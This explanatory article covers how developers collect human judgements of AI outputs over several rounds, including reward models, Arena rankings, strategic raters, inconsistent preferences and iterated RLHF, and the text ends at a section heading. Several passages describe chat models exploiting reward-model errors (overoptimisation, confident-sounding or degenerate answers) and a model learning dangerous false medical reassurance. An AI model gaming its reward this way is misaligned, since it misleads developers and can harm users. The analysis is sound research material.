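# Collecting human judgements of AI outputs over several rounds: protocol design, strategic raters and the evidence

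## How human judgements of AI outputs are collected and used

Human judgements of AI outputs are people's reports on how good a model's work is, such as which of two answers is better, whether a summary is accurate, or whether a reply is acceptable. Developers use them to train systems like ChatGPT and Claude, and both developers and outsiders use them to compare finished models. The people who give these judgements, called raters, may be paid workers, experts or ordinary users.

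Developers usually collect these judgements over several rounds. New outputs need judging as the model changes, raters look again at work they have already judged, and a rater's past record affects what they earn or how much their next report counts. Repetition lets developers correct mistakes, but it also gives raters time to work out what they stand to gain from different reports. The design problem is to arrange the rounds so that raters judge accurately and report their judgements honestly.

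### From one choice to a trained model

In a comparison, a rater judges which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. For example, a rater might read a model's two answers to a question about how to sleep better, one a single plain sentence and the other a long list with headings, and pick one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred output is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic still reduced the eight points to a plain choice between the two outputs before training on them.

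*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual reason for asking raters to compare outputs instead of marking them out of ten, which is that people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. However, a comparison does not measure either answer against an absolute standard, so the chosen answer may also be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

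To turn many choices into something a computer can optimise, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. Each output has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. The absolute level of the rewards has no meaning, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

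Nobody observes the rewards, so the developer trains a second model to predict them. This reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores one answer 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the rater picks the lower-scoring one. The loss changes with the gap between the scores at a rate of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. In this example, an unexpected choice therefore moves the scores almost three times as far as an expected one, whether the rater was careful or clicked at random.

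The final stage is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard version, no human reads the answers during this stage and the reward model stays fixed, so the chat model can exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the chat model's behaviour moves away from its starting point. Rawat notes that without this penalty, training can end in degenerate answers that score well.

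Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chat model directly on the comparisons. It rests on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so bad comparisons harm it too. RLHF is now only one part of training. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and AI models supply some of the judgements that people used to give. According to Lambert, it is not public how that work is divided between people and AI for the newest models. But people are still involved. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, Anthropic writes that it engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

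### Ranking finished models

The same kind of judgement can rank finished models. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the rest into scores. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

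The arithmetic is nearly the same as for a reward model, but the score here is for a whole model across whatever prompts visitors write, rather than for one answer to one prompt. Arena's method counts a tie as both a win and a loss, each with half the weight of a decisive vote, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

As that title suggests, the top of such a ranking can depend on very few votes. In the last full week of November 2026, only 26 points separated the first model on Arena's overall list (1,527) from the tenth (1,501), according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly roundup in Chinese. If Arena's points follow the chess convention, in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the leader would win about 54% of its decisive votes against the tenth model.

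Giving each model a single score is also a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this simplification against 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive meetings, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. On the reward scale, the gap was 0.61 rather than the 0.42 the formula predicts. The pattern was general and was strongest between versions of one model, where votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. The likely reason is that near-copies share most of their features, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. Developers make this comparison when they test a new version against the old one. The effect may extend to reward models, which often learn from two answers by the same model, but Bakshi and colleagues offer that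 only as a hypothesis.

### What repeats from round to round

A round is one cycle of asking for judgements. Before the next round, the outputs, the information raters see, their pay, or the weight given to their reports may change, so "several rounds" can describe quite different protocols.

The model being judged often changes between rounds. Developers want judgements on outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model's outputs have their own patterns and a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data company, worth about $500,000, which delivers comparisons weekly for six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to settle the instructions and discards much of that data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta went through 14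 such stages for Llama 2. When a developer repeats the full cycle of judging and training on the latest model's outputs, this is called iterated RLHF.

The raters may change along with the model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It also rose within individual voters, who were identified only by network address. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. So an absolute verdict such as "acceptable" meant something different a year later, while comparisons were much more stable. A developer who needs absolute verdicts can include some unchanged models in every round to measure this drift.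 When Chen and colleagues used votes on other frozen models to estimate and correct for each month's drift, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A rater who judges the same output a second time has different information, having seen what others said, discussed the case, or had more time. The developer hopes that the revised verdict is better, but the rater may have copied someone else's. In that case, ten reports contain less independent evidence than they did before the discussion.

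A developer may also use a rater's earlier reports to decide how much to pay them, how much weight to give their later reports, or whether to invite them back. This matters even if neither the output nor the rater's opinion changes, because each report now affects the rater's future as well as the output under judgement. A rater who cares about that future may misreport their opinion. They could also answer easy items honestly for weeks to gain influence, then use it to sway the result on the one item they care about.

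Judgements can also depend on one another within a round. A bundle is a set of judgements that the developer requests, limits or scores together. For example, ranking four answers to one prompt yields six comparisons from a single reading, so one misunderstanding can make several of them wrong. If a rater may reject at most 20 answers in 100, those 100 judgements form a bundle because each rejection leaves fewer for the other answers. A bonus that depends on a whole day's work also bundles that day's judgements. In long conversations where raters judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the answer they chose, as Lambert explains, so an early judgement determines which outputs are generated later.

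### Honest error, low effort and misreporting

A rater's report can be wrong because the rater is mistaken, did not try, or chose to report something other than what they think. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how differently these failures behave. If the true reward gap between two answers is 1, careful and honest raters choose the better one 73% of the time.

In honest error, a rater makes an effort and sincerely reports a belief that is wrong. Lambert lists known tendencies to favour long answers, certain formatting, answers that open well, and answers that flatter or agree with the rater. Suppose the worse answer is longer, and its length makes every rater overrate it by 1.5 on the reward scale. If the better answer's true lead is 1, the lead raters perceive is −0.5, and only 38% choose the better answer. Adding ten thousand raters with the same bias would only measure that 38% more precisely.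 A bonus for accuracy also does little for raters who cannot see the flaw. Better judgement does help, whether it comes from more time, tools for checking, expert raters, or a mix of people whose mistakes differ enough to cancel out.

Lack of effort is usually less destructive. If a fifth of all verdicts are coin flips, the better answer's share drops from 73% to 68%, and the reward gap that a developer would infer shrinks from 1 to 0.78. The better answer still ranks first, and the developer mainly loses money and precision. But a lazy rater may instead save time by always picking the longer answer, which produces the same data as a sincere preference for length. Better reading aids do not help raters who don't read, so the remedy is to make reading worthwhile through checks and pay that depends on the quality of the work.

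Deliberate misreporting does more harm per person. If a fifth of the verdicts come from people who always vote for the worse answer, the better answer's share falls to 58% and the inferred gap to 0.34. Once they supply about 32% of the verdicts, the worse answer comes out ahead. Training and tools would only make such raters better at misreporting. The remedy depends on the motive. Some raters misreport for money, for example by guessing what the majority will say because agreement earns a bonus, and a different payment rule can remove that temptation. Others want the model to favour a political view or a company's product, and may not care about the pay. The developer then has to change the aggregation rule (the method that combines many reports into one label, score or trained model) so that a false report gains them little or nothing.

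For most prompts no answer key exists, and on matters of taste or values there may be no correct verdict. A key would let the developer grade every report, show honest raters where they go wrong, and withhold pay from careless ones. Without one, the developer sees only where raters agree and disagree. An error or shortcut that all the raters share looks like consensus. A rater who disagrees with the majority may be careless or hostile, or may be the only one who noticed that the code does not run, so a rule that discards dissenters would also discard the rater who was right. The developer also cannot easily prove that someone lied about a preference.

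### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that people who have their own aims, and know things the rule-maker does not, produce the result the rule-maker wants. Game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out how people will behave, while mechanism designers start from the desired behaviour and work back to the rules for who reports what, how the reports are combined, and who gets paid.

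The rule a developer uses to combine scores can affect whether raters benefit from exaggerating. Suppose three raters score an answer from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Two of them report 4, while the third thinks the answer deserves 6 and wants the final score to be 6. If the third rater reports 6, the average is 4.67, but if they report 10, the average is exactly 6. If the developer uses the median (the middle score) instead, the result is 4 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

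A protocol is truthful, or incentive compatible, when a rater does best by reporting what they believe. Sometimes this holds only if the other raters are honest too. If honesty is best whatever the others do, the protocol is strategyproof. Neither property makes the raters' beliefs correct, and strategyproofness can lower the quality of the final model, as in work on RLHF that Rawat points to.

The idea has also reached AI safety research. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), considers a model that knows more about a task than the people who judge it, for example when it writes code whose behaviour they cannot predict by reading it. AISI assumes that the output has a true quality, knowable at least in theory, and asks how imperfect judges can still train the model to produce good outputs. It calls this "a mechanism design problem",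 using the term more broadly than economists do. It lists four questions: whether to weight reports by the rater's confidence, whether to pool them, whether raters should talk first or take longer, and how AI assistants might help raters. These questions mostly address honest error, and none concerns payment or raters who want to steer the model.

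## What it means for a judgement to be accurate

A judgement can be accurate only if there is something for it to match. Suppose a model writes a program that sorts a list, and a rater marks the program as bad. The rater may mean that it crashes, that they dislike its style, or that it breaks the developer's rule that every program needs comments. These are judgements about different things, and the developer would check each one differently.

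### Three targets

Some judgements are about a fact, such as whether a program the AI wrote runs. That doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a computer can check it quickly. Other facts are harder to check, such as whether a summary of a contract leaves out an important exception, but a rater can still get them right or wrong.

Other judgements report the rater's own preference. Only the rater knows the answer to "Which of these would you rather receive?" A developer who wants to find out what users like needs these reports even when the raters' tastes are unusual.

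The target can also be the developer's written standard. If the guidelines tell raters to reject any answer that gives a private person's address, the rater's job is to apply that rule, whether or not they agree with it. The developer can explain what it meant, but no set of guidelines covers every case.

Many collections ask only which output is better, so each rater has to decide what "better" means. Two raters may then choose different answers without disagreeing, because one means that answer A is more accurate and the other means that answer B is more pleasant to read. The reward model is trained on both judgements as if they answered the same question.

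### Extension, evidence and authority

How a developer should handle disagreement also depends on why it asked people for their judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for a developer who has no time to judge every output, and they should answer as the developer would. If two raters disagree, at least one has misjudged what the developer wants, and the developer can overrule either of them. OpenAI's researchers worked this way on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

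When judgements are used as evidence, raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. If they are judging a matter of fact, the developer should look for expertise, and a majority vote can make sense. With five independent raters, the majority is right 84% of the time if each rater is right 70% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%.

Raters can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Disagreement is then part of the answer, so if 60% of a representative sample find the lyric offensive, the developer should record that percentage. A plain "offensive" label would hide the other 40%. Coyne points out that developers often measure quality by how much raters agree, which suits questions about facts or the developer's own standards but makes little sense for questions about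 what a community thinks.

Under authority, the developer asks raters to decide a question on behalf of the public. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its verdict carries weight because its members represent the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them, so the developer can't overrule them just because it thinks they are mistaken. One of Coyne's examples is a chatbot asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether the chatbot should answer is a political choice. Majority rule is a reasonable default, since people who lose one vote may win the next, but a minority that keeps losing may have a claim to extra weight. Coyne leaves the exact rule open.

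Mixing these approaches causes problems. If a developer recruits a representative sample of the public and then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff, the sample is no longer representative. Vague instructions have a similar effect. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that a rater could interpret this according to company policy, their own views or the community's. That confusion may partly explain why raters in published studies often agree so little.

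It can be hard to tell which approach a developer took. In 2022, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes their judgements as evidence, partly because Anthropic chose raters for the sophistication of their conversations. But letting raters interpret the words as they see fit could just as well be a request for their own preferences.

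### Raters who have no preference to report

A rater may also have no settled judgement. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when people judge AI outputs.

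Responses differ in how much they reveal about the rater's values. A non-attitude reveals nothing. A constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, reveals a little but may change with the wording of the question. A genuine preference reveals the most and tends to stay the same when the rater is asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues add a fourth category, measurement artifacts, for cases where the rater misread the task or the output.

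To check whether a rater is consistent, a developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or compare the rater's verdicts on related items. These checks don't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind", because that rater applies the wrong criterion consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the idea on two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored AI replies in conversations. They found 44 cases in which the same rater had scored an identical reply, from the same AI model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see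 as balanced or as evasive. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real but unsettled view.

Those labels rest on the researchers' own opinion of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They labelled all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, which is nearly guaranteed if they assume nobody has views about greetings. The 44 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. They report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, but this probably overstates the problem, because they matched the pairs by prompt, and two different replies to one prompt can deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs they started from had the same reply.

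The other dataset, PluriHarms, gives cleaner evidence that wording matters. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be. For three pairs of requests that one researcher judged to mean the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The share of gaps this large ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about bank executives to 24% for the reactor pair. However, the reactor requests may not be equivalent, since a reader might see sabotage in one and reckless operation in the other.

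### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are better if those raters were clicking at random, but if they saw harm differently, the developer has discarded a point of view.

For this test, Ghafouri and colleagues did not use repeated questions. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

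$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from a random selection of the same rater's scores}}$$

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores within the theme vary as much as their scores in general. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also result from careful distinctions within the theme. Suppose five privacy requests range from a question about what records schools keep to a demand for a child's home address. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of seriousness will get a value near 1 if their other scores are equally spread out. A rater who gives all five an 80 gets 0, the best possible value. The measure can therefore give better values to people who condemn a whole topic than to people who separate mild cases from serious ones.

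This could help explain why the supposedly consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Raters' inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm scores, so when the simulation removed the inconsistent half, it also removed many of the more permissive raters, and the verdicts moved towards "harmful".

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The simulation repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. Small panels also disagree by chance. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Repeated draws average out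 some of this variation, but the researchers would need to repeat the simulation with a random half of the raters removed to see how many changes come from inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether the filter would single out particular groups. Age, sex, race, income, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. That is reassuring about demographic bias, but the filter could still exclude people for holding a permissive view of harm. In their statistical model, the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variation and the individual rater for only 11%, so discarding all of a rater's judgements is a crude remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

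Repeating questions is a fairer test because it compares raters with themselves, which allows for stable but unusual opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and ask for at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater to estimate consistency reliably. In their example, repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 collection. A changed answer still doesn't prove that the rater has no preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an output whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73% of the time. If this reflects randomness within each rater, two separate choices by the same rater will contradict each other 39% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that non-attitudes cannot be distinguished from constructed preferences by repetition alone.

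### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A rater may also have a firm opinion that the available options cannot express. For example, a rater may find it reasonable to read a joke about a politician either as a toxic personal insult or as acceptable satire. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They compare forced choice, where the rater must pick one verdict, with response sets, where the rater marks every verdict they consider reasonable.

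The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose 40 of 100 raters pick "toxic" and 60 pick "not toxic", but 30% of those 60 would also have accepted "toxic". Then the share who find "toxic" reasonable is

$$0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.58$$

A developer who blocks outputs that at least half of raters could call toxic would block this one, although only 40% chose that label. With only the forced choices, the developer wouldn't know about the 30% and could conclude only that between 40% and 100% of raters could call the output toxic.

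Guerdan and colleagues studied how forced choice affects the evaluation of AI judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of people. Developers usually choose a judge by how well its verdicts match those of human raters. Suppose a judge and human raters consider exactly the same verdicts reasonable, but in borderline cases the judge picks "toxic" where people pick "not toxic". Under forced choice this judge scores poorly, and one that assesses the cases less well may rank above it.

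In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual forced-choice methods selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. A preliminary version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives an example with two older models. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first for judging the fluency of summaries, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the estimate's error.

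No human raters gave response sets in these experiments. Only the AI judges answered both ways, and Guerdan and colleagues used those answers to set a plausible range for people. They also defined good performance in terms of response sets, which gives their method an advantage. The results show how much the ranking can change if people's answers leave out as much as the AI judges' answers do. Adding human data would take little effort, since about 100 ratings collected both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit. A developer can also offer a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it.

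Indeterminacy makes non-attitudes harder to identify. A rater who accepts both verdicts on the joke might pick "toxic" one week and "not toxic" the next without any change of opinion. This would look like inconsistency in a repeated forced choice, but if the rater could give a response set, they would mark both verdicts each time.

### A blunt but correct medical answer

Suppose a user with back pain asks whether they can take twice the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a week. Answer A is "No. That can destroy your liver." Answer B sympathises with the pain and falsely says that a week at that dose is fine for a healthy adult. A rater chooses B.

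If the question was which answer is medically correct, the rater is wrong, and would be even if every other rater had chosen B. Coyne treats medication dosage as a matter of factual evidence, so the developer should ask people who know about medicines and ignore how popular each answer is.

If the question was which answer the rater would rather receive, choosing B may be an accurate report. The rater may have believed the false claim about the dose, and might switch to A on learning the truth, but did prefer B when asked. Training on the report would teach the model to reassure people even when reassurance is dangerous.

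When judgements are checked against written guidelines, whether the rater is right depends on the wording. If the guidelines put accuracy before tone, the rater who chose B is wrong. If they only require the more caring answer, B may be the correct verdict, and whoever wrote the guidelines is at fault.

Suppose the developer corrects B to give the same warning as A, but more kindly. The two answers now differ in tone, not in medical content. Coyne would leave questions of tone mostly to the developer, whose product and reputation are at stake, although raters may know more about what customers like. Unless the guidelines limit how blunt an answer may be, a rater who picks A and a rater who picks B can both be right about their own tastes. Discussion might change one rater's mind, but it would not show that the rater's earlier report was false.

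A developer can therefore call a rater wrong about a fact, or about a written standard clear enough to decide the case, but not about the rater's own preference. It can find only that the rater misreported the preference, misunderstood the question or had no preference to report. If the developer instead asks raters to predict which answer most patients would prefer, the raters can be wrong, and a survey of patients would show it.

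## New rounds of judgements as the model changes

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those that raters have judged, but reinforcement learning makes the chat model's outputs less like them. Iterated RLHF addresses this by having raters judge the new outputs.

### Why one batch goes out of date

Suppose raters compare summaries from a weak model that gets many facts wrong. The reward model learns that accurate summaries beat inaccurate ones. After some training, nearly every summary is accurate, so the reward model has to rank them on finer points that the comparisons rarely tested. If it happens to give a little extra reward for a confident tone, training now favours the summaries that sound most confident.

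To measure how far a model has moved, developers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is also the usual basis for the penalty that keeps the chat model near its starting point. For a given prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \text{average of } \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \text{ over answers } y \text{ from the trained model}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model writes the answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model does. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this figure can exceed 25, citing Anthropic's training runs. A typical answer is then $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times as likely to come from the trained model as from the starting one. The starting model might have put the same idea in other words, but even a large batch of its answers could easily contain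 nothing similar.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested how long a reward model stays reliable as a chat model trains on its scores. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a chat model on the first reward model's scores. The two reward models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first scored the chat model higher than the second did, which suggests that the chat model was exploiting errors specific to the first. The test cannot reveal errors that both reward models share.

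This failure is called overoptimisation: the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that raters would see stalls or falls.

### Iterated RLHF step by step

Xiong and colleagues describe iterated RLHF in batches, the form that Anthropic and Meta have used. The developer may begin with an existing set of comparisons. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on every comparison collected so far.
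2. Train the chat model to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
3. Draw new prompts. For each one, the new chat model writes one answer and a second model writes another.
4. Ask raters which answer is better, and add their choices to the data.

After the last round, the developer tests the chat models from all the rounds and keeps the best, which may not be the newest.

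In step 2 of round $t$, training looks for the chat model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\text{average of } r_t(y) \;-\; \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r_t$ is the current reward model and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The original model $\pi_0$ stays the same in every round, so the penalty counts the total distance moved and not only the latest step.

The second model chosen in step 3 determines what the developer learns. If the existing comparisons already cover a wide range of answers, the developer can use the original model again. Otherwise, Xiong and colleagues choose a model whose answers differ from the first model's in ways the reward model is unsure about, and they limit how much the answers may differ. Nobody can calculate that uncertainty exactly for a large neural network, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic, for example, paired snapshots from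 different points in the same training run.

For this second method, Xiong and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible model grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it doesn't cover raters who misreport on purpose. It also defines the best model by the rewards behind the raters' choices, so if every rater overrates long answers, more rounds will bring the model closer to writing long answers.

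The developer also has to decide how often to repeat the cycle. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares several schedules. Offline collection gathers all the judgements on the starting model's outputs. Periodic collection retrains after a fixed number of judgements (25,600 in the paper's experiments), and online collection updates both models after every 64. Shorter rounds keep the judged outputs closer to what the current model produces, but they take more computing if each round retrains from scratch.

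### The record from 2019 to 2024

The first large test with real raters had mixed results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had workers hired through Scale AI pick the best of four outputs, and trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on their choices. In the online version of the test, workers judged the current model's outputs throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, workers judged only the starting model's outputs.

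Collecting new judgements as the model changed made no real difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 judgements each, the online model beat the offline model in 50% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 52% for description. For summaries, with 60,000 judgements each, the online model won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have needed very little data. Their summary results were also noisy. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 judgements beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

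Continuous collection also made it harder to check the raters. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on their judgements. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batches were the better compromise, because a developer can check a whole batch before using it. The pause between batches also gives the developer time to adjust each rater's weight for the next round.

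In Anthropic's 2022 collection, Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and chat models roughly every week and gave the new chat models to the crowdworkers. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the comparisons varied.

To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two chat models with the same settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from the early models. The other used the same number, with about 15,000 from each of three sources: the early models, early models with answers filtered by a reward model, and the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chat model. This is good evidence for collecting judgements on better outputs, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of the filtering.

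The raters' judgements also became harder to predict as the models improved. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with the raters on 74% of new comparisons from the early models, 70% from the filtered outputs and 67% from the weekly models. This is expected under the Bradley–Terry formula, since two good answers usually have closer rewards than a good one and a bad one. Later rounds may therefore need more judgements to settle each question.

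Meta worked on a larger scale. According to Xiong and colleagues, it collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and kept another 1.5 million from public datasets in the training mix throughout. Lambert reports 14 stages, which gives an average of about 100,000 new comparisons per stage. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds, each with new preference judgements.

### What is known of practice in 2025 and 2026

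Less has been published about the newest models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the method as widely adopted in industry, but the reports it cites for this include Anthropic's and OpenAI's from 2022. Lambert's 2026 textbook, which gives an example of weekly deliveries from a data company, is better evidence that batches are still common. The passage quoted earlier from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 does not give the number of rounds.

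More is known about some open models, whose developers have partly replaced human judgements with other methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, paired answers from a large and a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 used datasets in which an AI judge scored the answers. Such methods make new rounds cheap, but they cannot show whether people's preferences have changed.

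### Choosing the next comparisons

A developer who pays for judgements wants each one to improve the reward model as much as possible. Active selection aims to do this by using the current reward model to decide what to ask raters next.

Melikidze and colleagues built a system that collects judgements in rounds. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers. A set of small reward models then scores every answer, and the spread of their scores shows how uncertain the estimate is. The system picks two answers, sends them to a judge to choose the better one, retrains the reward models and moves on to the next batch of prompts.

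One of their rules, DeltaUCB, looks for a pair that could plausibly differ a lot in quality. Suppose the system estimates the rewards of three answers as follows:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 |

DeltaUCB selects A and C because A could lead C by as much as 4.5, but could lead B by at most 3. It does so even though A and B are furthest apart by the best estimates. A rule based only on which result is least predictable would select B and C.

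Chat models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DeltaUCB, or by a related rule, did better on benchmarks than models trained on 60,000 comparisons of randomly chosen answers. The reduction in data was smaller for a separate reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full set without active selection. Choosing comparisons with the least predictable result raised the chat model's average benchmark score by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random choice and 0.120 for DeltaUCB.

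A large language model, not people, made the judgements. The rounds also updated only the reward models used for selection, because the answers came from a fixed pool of 30 models and not from the chat model in training. A developer would have to weigh the judgements saved against the compute needed to generate 30 answers to every prompt.

The best pairs also depend on what the judgements are for. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated raters who ranked 100 fixed items. Their best method paired items that were about equally likely to win. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. Close pairs help to establish an exact order, but Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with a clear difference in quality worked better for training a chat model.

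Asghari and colleagues combined selection with continuous updating. Their system used fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. That tenfold reduction reflects several changes at once, including a small adjustment that stopped the online training from collapsing. The simulated rater, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, also scored the final results, so a chat model that learned to exploit its errors would have done well on the test. Their forecast of a thousandfold reduction at one million choices is an extrapolation.

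### Whether more rounds cure overoptimisation

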